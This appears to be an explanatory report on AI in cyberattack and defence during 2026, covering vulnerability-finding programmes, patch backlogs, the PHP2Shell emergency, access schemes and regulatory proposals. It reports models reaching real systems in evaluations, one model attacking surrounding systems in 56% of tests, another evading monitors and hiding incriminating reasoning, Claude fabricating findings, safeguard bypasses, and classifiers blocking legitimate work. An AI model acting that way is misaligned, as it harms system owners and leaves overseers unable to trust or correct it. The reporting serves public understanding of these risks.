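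In accidents during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). Most got in by basic means. These cases show that real targets are sometimes easier than practice ones, though not that a model can defeat a well-defended company. Two of the victims in Anthropic's incidents hadn't noticed anything, so a test without active defenders is fairly realistic for some companies.

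## Attacks and repairs since both sides gained these tools

In November 2025, a year before GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest practice network, Anthropic disclosed that spies had used Claude Code to attack real organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (Qasim, 2025) reports that the attackers broke into a small number of them.

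Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, as SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports. If people's working time also fell by 80–90%, the same team could attack five to ten times as many organizations.

Ars Technica reported at the time that outside researchers questioned the estimate. Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers on their networks. It also had a commercial interest, since it argued in its report that defenders need models like Claude. Anthropic conceded in the same report that Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made results up, so the attackers had to check its work. The 2026 tests make it easier to believe that an agent could do most of an intrusion, but they can't confirm how much an older model did in 2025.

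### Attacks since the summer of 2026

For much of 2026, officials expected a wave of attacks they couldn't yet see. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform cyberattacks within months. By late September, Martin reported, software makers were issuing fixes at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

On 24 November the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said that organizations in several sectors had reported incidents, as quoted by Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. Some attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attackers a foothold inside a network, according to Faisal (2026) in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*.

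The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their agents used tools already available to ordinary criminals. The agency attributed the low cost largely to attack software that anyone can obtain, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones.

Cheaper attacks can do a lot of harm even if they are no cleverer. Suppose an attempt on a small organization's website costs a criminal £50 in time, succeeds once in 200 tries and brings in £4,000 when it does. The average return is £20, so the attack isn't worth making. If an agent cuts the cost to £2, each attempt makes an average profit of £18, and it pays to attack every small website with the same weakness. The library may have been safe for years only because attacking it wasn't worth anyone's time.

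Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of these breaches are thought to involve AI, but the count doesn't show how many. It could also overstate the number of separate attacks, because one break-in at a shared supplier can lead many companies to file reports.

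The FBI issued its own warning on 5 December, saying that attackers had been running AI-enabled campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors worldwide, as quoted in Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). Earlier that week CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, said it had responded to "numerous" such attacks. The FBI did not name victims or give the number of incidents, so its warning is good evidence that the attacks are happening but little evidence of how common they are. People still choose the targets and supervise the agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026).

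The FBI's warning centres on an open-source program built for authorized security testing. Attackers began misusing it within weeks of its release in July. GitHub stopped hosting it on 8 October, but it kept spreading. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports 8,427 copies visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596, or 90%, first appeared after the removal. Some of these belong to researchers and legitimate testers.

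### How defenders look for flaws first

Defenders began using similar agents before the rise in attacks. In late 2024, Google's Big Sleep agent found an unknown flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and SQLite's developers fixed it before it reached an official release. In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, previously known only to attackers, in time to prevent its use.

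A month later DARPA, the US defence research agency, held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The seven finalists found 54 flaws that the organizers had planted in real programs, and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that were already in the programs. Each task cost about $152 on average. The results were encouraging because the systems repaired most of what they found, although they didn't have to persuade maintainers to accept the repairs.

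The models have since improved. They found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations access to its Mythos models to search for flaws in important software. About 50 initial partners had made more than 10,000 findings by early June, according to *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026). Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself and reports what it finds.

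Large software makers are fixing more flaws than ever before. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 in October, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume, according to Krebs on Security. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the team behind Linux, an operating system that runs much of the internet, patched more than a thousand flaws in the same month. These totals don't show how many flaws remain, because a high count can mean that a maker is clearing out old faults, that its code is bad, or both.

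### From finding a flaw to a safe computer

Finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone by itself. Suppose a researcher's agent finds one in an open-source program that the library uses to display book covers. The researcher reports it privately to the program's maintainers, who confirm that it is real, write a fix that doesn't break anything else, and release a new version. The library stays vulnerable until its engineer installs that version, and so does every other user of the program until they do the same.

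Releasing a fix also creates a risk, because attackers who didn't know about the flaw can learn of it from the announcement. Anyone who hasn't yet installed the fix is then easier to attack than before.

Anthropic (2026) publishes counts for most of these steps. By 2 November its own search of open-source software had produced the following figures.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude found | 37,966 |
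| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed in the project's code | 629 |
| Fix installed by users | not known |

The first delay comes before flaws are reported to the maintainers. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the findings, and Anthropic says that many confirmed flaws are still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Only 1,862 of the reports had gone through the firms' review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers, some of whom had asked for unchecked findings. Those reports arrive sooner, but the maintainers then have to filter out the false ones.

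The second delay comes after the report. Maintainers had acknowledged about 71% of the reports and fixed about 12% of the flaws.

### The dispute over Project Glasswing's results

VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, gives a much lower figure for fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity examined Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. After he excluded 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn from the total of 7,349, 217 were marked as fixed, 4,866 were reported but not marked as fixed, and 193 were not yet reported (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). By this count, maintainers had fixed 217 of 5,083 reported flaws, or about 4%.

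Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 fixes because it counts every fix a project has made since receiving the report, even if the maintainers never replied. Only 217 of those have the status "fixed" in the ledger, according to *Glasswing* (2026) by the German technology site KIberblick. The 12% figure is therefore probably closer to the truth, though by either figure most of the reported flaws remain open.

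The choice of count affects the trend even more. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that Anthropic's total rose by nearly 12,000 findings between September and November, while the ledger gained only 15 fixes. But Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) notes that the dashboard already listed 421 fixes in September. By the dashboard's count, maintainers fixed about 208 flaws in those two months, so repairs hadn't stalled.

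Projects are still falling behind on repairs. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*), and projects had fixed 97 of them. The share fixed has since doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of reported flaws still unfixed has tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

Garrity also takes the duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), an entry marked "duplicate" is the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Anthropic lists a flaw as withdrawn if someone outside the company had already reported it. The duplicates therefore suggest that Anthropic's record-keeping is untidy, not that outsiders are reporting the flaws first.

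Garrity's criticism of the workload is stronger. Daniel Stenberg of the curl project, who had stopped paying for reports in January after a flood of false ones, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he assessed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still needed a decision. Anthropic's dashboard lists 94.2% of reviewed findings as real, but that figure covers only findings that the security firms reviewed, and it includes known bugs and ones that the maintainers don't intend to fix. In an analysis that VulnCheck cites, maintainers rated only 51.3% of flaws as high or critical, while Claude gave those ratings to 91.5%, which is too many for the ratings to help maintainers decide which reports to read first.

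More checking before each report might help. KIberblick's own small programme checked 120 findings in 15 projects before reporting them, and the projects have fixed 80% of them. But checking takes time, and it is already Anthropic's bottleneck. The public ledger also leaves out one of Glasswing's main benefits. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can repair flaws in their own products without listing them there, so outsiders can't tell how large that benefit is.

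### Twice as many known flaws

Most newly published flaws receive a CVE number, an entry in an international catalogue of vulnerabilities. VulnCheck counted 100,222 entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another tracker had 97,664 the next morning. Both counts are more than double the 48,150 that the second tracker recorded for the whole of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws. Anthropic accounts for 442 entries, or about 0.5%, so many others must be searching too.

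VulnCheck says that attackers exploit about 1.4% of these flaws, a share that has stayed steady. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 670 of 48,150 flaws and about 1,400 of 100,222, so doubling the total also doubles the number exploited. Google's figures also show an increase in exploitation, of almost 100%, according to Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*.

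This calculation needs some caution. Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploitation, deliberately does not divide one count by the other. More organizations can now issue CVE numbers, so the total can grow without any more flaws being found. The dates in the lists of exploited flaws show when someone added each entry, which may be long after the first attack.

The doubling also seems to conflict with the NCSC's statement on 3 November that experts hadn't yet seen exploitation rise in line with discoveries, but the two may be based on different measures. A flaw counts once in the exploited total whether attackers use it against one company or ten thousand, so either the number of exploited flaws or the number of victims can double while the other stays the same. The NCSC's later statement was about AI-assisted attacks, which can increase while total attacks barely change if criminals are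 switching tools.

So far, attackers have made little use of the flaws that AI finds. In July, VulnCheck put the share exploited at about 1% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). Attackers had exploited two of the 442 flaws attributed to Anthropic. Projects may have fixed the worst flaws in time, or attackers may still have enough old ones to work with. Many of the listings are also only weeks old.

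### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 defenders had to go through the whole chain in a few days. Security researchers used models from OpenAI and Google to audit PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. They found two critical flaws that had been there for years and could let an outsider take control of a web server without logging in.

The researchers reported the flaws privately, which should have given PHP's maintainers time to prepare a fix before attackers knew where to look, but word leaked early. *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026) reports that several security companies saw attempts to use the flaws before an official fix was available. Many people feared that AI would help attackers build on the leaked information faster than the maintainers could respond.

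PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October. Website operators around the world had to decide whether to stay online until they could install the fixes, and many shut down as a precaution. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, were among those that temporarily limited access. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that going offline that day didn't necessarily mean a site had been hacked.

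The known damage was small. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK. That was only five days after the fixes, and an intruder stealing data quietly may go unnoticed for months.

*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the flaws "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and said that AI had found them before attackers did. The first claim is easy to accept, but the second is hard to prove because an attacker who had used the flaws sparingly in earlier years might have left no trace. Even so, the audit allowed PHP's developers to remove two serious flaws that a later attacker with a similar model might have found.

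Site owners still had to apply the fixes after they were published. Older sites were the hardest to repair, according to Digital Matters' *PHP2Shell* (2026). If the library's website depends on features that newer versions of PHP have dropped, its engineer may have to rewrite part of the site before she can update. Fadilpašić's *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (2026) reports that on 26 October researchers disclosed another related flaw, which PHP's developers didn't treat as an emergency.

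Most flaws get far less attention than these. The makers of OpenEMR, a free medical records program, estimate that 100,000 providers with over 200 million patients use it. VulnCheck published a batch of flaws in it on 8 November and set up decoy copies in seven countries. Attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. Baines (2026) reports in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* that the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks over the next 23 days. A small clinic that installs updates once a month would have been exposed for most of that time. Baines doesn't establish that the attackers used AI, and they may not have needed it once the flaws were public.

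### When the repair causes the outage

Installing every fix at once isn't safe either, because an update can break software that used to work. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, among others. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. But the Associated Press reported that the US director of national intelligence attributed the agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found.

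Whether the library should test an update first depends on how likely an attack is in the meantime. Suppose attackers have a 1% chance of breaking in during a day of testing, and a break-in would cost £100,000. Waiting then costs £1,000 on average. If an untested update has a 5% chance of taking the website down, and an outage would cost £4,000, installing it immediately costs £200 on average, so the engineer shouldn't wait. For a minor flaw with a 0.01% chance of attack that day, waiting costs £10 on average, so she should test first.

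Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of published flaws, so most updates are probably closer to the second case. It is hard to tell which case applies when hundreds of fixes arrive together. A severity score alone is a poor guide because it describes how bad an attack would be, not how likely it is.

### Who gains from better tools

Defenders have some lasting advantages. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and a single fix can protect every user who installs it. A given model can find only a limited number of flaws in a program, so if the program's developers search with that model first and fix everything it finds, an attacker with the same model finds nothing. In time, developers could search every change before release, much as they already run tests. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, accepts that AI lets people find and fix flaws faster than ever.

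Attackers may gain during the transition because they can act as soon as they have a working agent. David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely. He quotes the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker loses nothing if an agent crashes a stranger's server, but a defender's agent that shuts down the wrong server may close a hospital's booking system, so several people have to agree before it may act. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defence struggles to keep up.

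The repair backlog supports him. An organization's average number of announced but unfixed flaws equals the number announced each month multiplied by the average number of months it takes to install a fix. If ten flaws a month affect the library's software and each fix takes three months to install, about 30 are open at any time. If AI doubles the monthly number to 20, about 60 are open, unless the engineer keeps the backlog at 30 by cutting the delay to six weeks. If nothing else changes, better searching therefore makes the library less safe at first, because it makes previously unknown flaws public.

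Defenders should still search for flaws, because attackers will search for them anyway. The case for searching gets stronger as attackers' models improve, as long as repairs can keep pace. DARPA's competition suggests that agents can write many of the patches too, so the slowest steps may soon be the ones where a person has to approve or install a fix.

On the evidence so far, the transition favours attackers, though it has done less harm than many people feared. AI-assisted attacks rose in the autumn while thousands of reported flaws remained open, but most of the attacks used weaknesses that good basic security would have removed. How long this lasts depends partly on how quickly models improve. The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy results in December with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), in which it says that the progress of frontier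 models changes every organization's risk calculation.

The long-run advantage also depends on somebody repairing the software. Each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed, and agents are adding new code that needs checking. Large companies can afford to search for flaws and patch them continuously. A clinic with an old records system, or a factory whose control software comes from a company that no longer exists, may have no one to provide a fix.

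## Limits on who may use the strongest cyber abilities

A model that can find software flaws for an engineer can find the same flaws for a criminal, a problem known as dual use. For example, an engineer at a library might give an agent the code for the loan page and ask whether one borrower could see another's record. If the page comes from an open-source program, an attacker can download the same code and ask the same question. The model receives the same text from both, so it can't reliably determine who is asking or why.

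A request to repair code is still ambiguous, because the repair shows where the flaw was. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models after learning, as the company understood it, of a way to bypass their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the method was essentially to ask a model to read code and fix its flaws. Anthropic objected that defenders use this ability every day, which is true, but attackers could use it too.

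A user's purpose is often clearer when they ask for an exploit. But security testers also write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves maintainers from investigating false reports. Companies even hire testers to break into their live networks. A blanket ban on such requests would stop these testers along with the criminals.

### What a "Critical" rating means

OpenAI rates its models under its Preparedness Framework, a set of company rules for severe risks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model reaches "Critical", the highest level for cybersecurity, if it meets either of two conditions:

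- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On 1 September GPT-6 Astra became the first model to receive this rating. The rating allows release but requires stronger safeguards during development and before release. These must address both criminal use of the model and harmful actions that the model takes without authorization. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards, then released the model on 3 September.

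To test for unauthorized actions, OpenAI gave models very hard security tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Together, these results suggest that Astra is less likely to misbehave than Sol, but that its misbehaviour could be harder to detect.

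OpenAI both set the threshold and judged that Astra's safeguards were good enough. The AI Security Institute's tests support the rating, but the rating doesn't measure whether the safeguards work. The threshold also applies only to OpenAI, so a competitor with an equally capable model can set a different one.

### Release to selected organizations

Anthropic went further in April 2026 by withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public and giving it only to its partners in Project Glasswing, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more organizations.

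A restricted release gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have a similar model, but that time may be short. If open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months, as the AI Security Institute estimated in mid-2026, one would have matched Mythos Preview between August and November. By 2 November, open-source projects had fixed only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The institute's estimate may not hold for a jump as large as Mythos Preview's, and the open-source figure excludes flaws that Glasswing's partners have repaired in their own products. Still, a few months is short compared with the time repairs take.

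*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* compares the restricted release with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2 for fear of disinformation and spam. People welcomed its successor, GPT-3, and society adjusted to the faults of later models. The article accepts that Anthropic's caution may be justified. The evidence of danger is stronger this time, since Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network within weeks of the announcement.

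Anthropic has since released a newer model in a public and a restricted version. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public version, Claude Fable 5.1, has been available since 1 September and either declines high-risk cybersecurity and life sciences requests or passes them to an Opus model. The restricted version, Claude Mythos 5.1, relaxes these limits for vetted defenders and researchers. This gives the public the model's coding ability, but anyone who got past Fable's safeguards would be using the same underlying model as the vetted defenders.

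### Verified access for security professionals

A scheme limited to chosen organizations leaves out many people who protect software, including independent researchers. OpenAI therefore introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that the company later began expanding the program to thousands of people and hundreds of teams. OpenAI also released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests and can analyse a finished program without its source code. This helps people who study malware, because they usually don't have the source code.

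OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* prohibits even verified users from stealing data, creating or spreading malware, and testing systems destructively or without permission. For Astra, the company initially limited advanced security work to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders afterwards.

The library's engineer would probably never apply to join such a scheme, but she might buy a security service from a company that belongs to one. In June, OpenAI began letting approved security companies use GPT-5.5 with trusted access in the products they sell, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026).

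An identity check can't establish what someone intends to do, so a verified tester could still misuse the model. A criminal could also steal the tester's password. Stricter checks reduce these risks but are likely to exclude more students and volunteers who can't show that an employer vouches for them.

### Refusals and automatic screening

Most users never go through such checks, so developers also restrict what their models will do. They train them to refuse harmful requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that scan for signs of misuse and can stop the model's work.

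In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get round these limits, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited security requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers don't rely on refusals alone because repeated attempts can still succeed. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). This isn't the chance of a successful attack, because real attempts aren't independent and the classifiers may stop a request that the model accepts.

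Anthropic distinguishes narrow bypasses, which produce some prohibited help in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, internal and outside testers spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards without finding a universal bypass. The company still expects someone to find one eventually, and doubts that any developer can currently prevent every bypass.

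Screening also blocks honest users. If 100 of 100,000 security requests come from criminals, a classifier that blocks 2% of legitimate requests would stop 1,998 of them, about 20 times the number of criminal requests. Making the classifier less sensitive would block fewer honest users but let more criminals through.

Anthropic acknowledges that many users called Fable 5's safeguards too broad. When the model returned in July with more safeguards, some users complained that it restricted coding more than before, and Anthropic said that some routine coding tasks would go to an Opus model. OpenAI likewise warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work unrelated to security. In Codex, the user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but on OpenAI's developer platform the task stops. An agent left running there overnight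 may stop after ten minutes without the engineer finding out until morning.

Artificial Analysis measures part of this burden by recording how often models refuse tasks in its coding benchmarks on safety grounds. It counts a refusal whether the attempt ends there, leaving the user with no result, or another model finishes the task, perhaps with a worse result. The benchmarks consist of software tasks and technical questions, so many of the refusals are probably false alarms. But these refusal rates are a poor measure of the burden on security professionals, whose ordinary work looks much more like an attack.

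Better training can make a model handle unsafe requests more safely and refuse fewer harmless ones. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than Sol on both counts across its wider safety tests.

### Account monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring can take earlier conversations into account, because a request that looks innocent by itself may look different alongside the user's other requests. The model also refuses a broader range of security requests from accounts the company considers high-risk. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to study and stop bypasses. It says this policy causes real problems with customers. A hospital whose rules forbid leaving patients' details with a supplier, for example, might be unable to use the model.

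Monitoring can lead a company to close an account, but it can't recover data that an attacker has already stolen. Monitoring also depends on knowing who is using the account. The NCSC found that some attackers buy illegally resold access to closed models. The developer then sees the reseller's account rather than the attacker's, and if the developer closes it, the attacker may just buy access from another reseller.

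### Open-weight models

None of these measures can control an open-weight model on an attacker's own computer. The developer can't see the requests, close an account or withdraw the model, and the attacker can remove its safeguards. The NCSC named cheap open models as another reason AI-assisted attacks had become so inexpensive. Restrictions on closed models can still keep the strongest abilities from most attackers for some months, but they do little to prevent the simpler attacks the agency saw in the autumn.

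Yet the features that make open models hard to control also help defenders. A hospital can run one on its own computers and keep its records there. A security tester can use one without a company's classifier interrupting the work. Nobody can switch off an open model from outside, whereas Fable 5's customers lost access in a single evening in June. Low prices also matter to volunteers who maintain important software.

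The risk of releasing an open model depends largely on what it can do that available models can't. If criminals can already download something equally capable, another open model gives them little. But if an open model were the first that could take over a well-defended network, its developer couldn't withdraw it after discovering the danger, as it could with a closed model. There is therefore a stronger case for testing open models before release with their safeguards removed.

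### The US restrictions of summer 2026

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. To comply, the company disabled both models for everyone.

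The government gave no details of its concern in its letter, and Anthropic could only infer which report had prompted the order. Anthropic said the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without a bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem.

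The government first relaxed the order by letting approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the restrictions on both of its models (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

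The episode showed that the government could take a leading model off the market within hours without a new law. Export controls are a poor way to separate attackers from defenders, though, because the order excluded foreign security researchers and did not restrict American criminals. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

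### Proposals for new laws

Congress had not created such a process by early December. According to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), the main AI companies had signed a voluntary agreement at the White House on 29 September.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, a speed limit on AI improving itself, and measures to control the pace of the most advanced AI. The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The government could also block the training or release of a dangerous model. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

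The wait is a response to coding agents that speed up AI research. It would give evaluators time to find problems in a model, such as cheating, before that model writes the tests used to train its successor. But a model the company had already released could still help attackers during the wait.

Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period of 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei wants the law to require. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to better secure the model's trained parameters and improve its alignment. A company that waits alone risks falling behind its competitors. Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

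Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

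Any such limit needs a measure, and Jakub Pachocki has suggested perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts text. Perplexity would be a poor guide to the danger of cyberattacks because it doesn't capture the effects of reinforcement learning. That training could make a model much better at breaking into computers without pushing it past the limit.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to keep competitors out. He argues that large AI companies can afford the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses that build small custom models can't. If the required testing cost $2 million per model, testing one model would take about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue from July to September, but 20% of a year's revenue at a start-up with $10 million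 in annual revenue.

Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the details of its plan, but it doesn't show that testing is unnecessary. A law that applied only to the most capable models would answer much of Sacks's objection about cost. But it would leave out smaller downloadable models, which safety advocates consider dangerous because users can customize them and remove most of their safeguards. Including those models would bring back the cost problem.

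Sacks would rather rely on product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, than have the government approve models (Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). Liability doesn't delay safe products, and it gives companies a reason to prevent harm that no regulator thought of. But it compensates victims only after an attack, and only if they can show which model was involved. They may be unable to do so if the criminal used a free model and left no trace of which one.

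*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been received coldly outside Anthropic. But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January and that their leaders support AI legislation. The White House may still oppose a bill.

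A US law would also have little power over a Chinese company that publishes its models for anyone to download. Amodei wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, have disagreed about China and open models all year. The White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but it wouldn't limit which models either country's companies may release.
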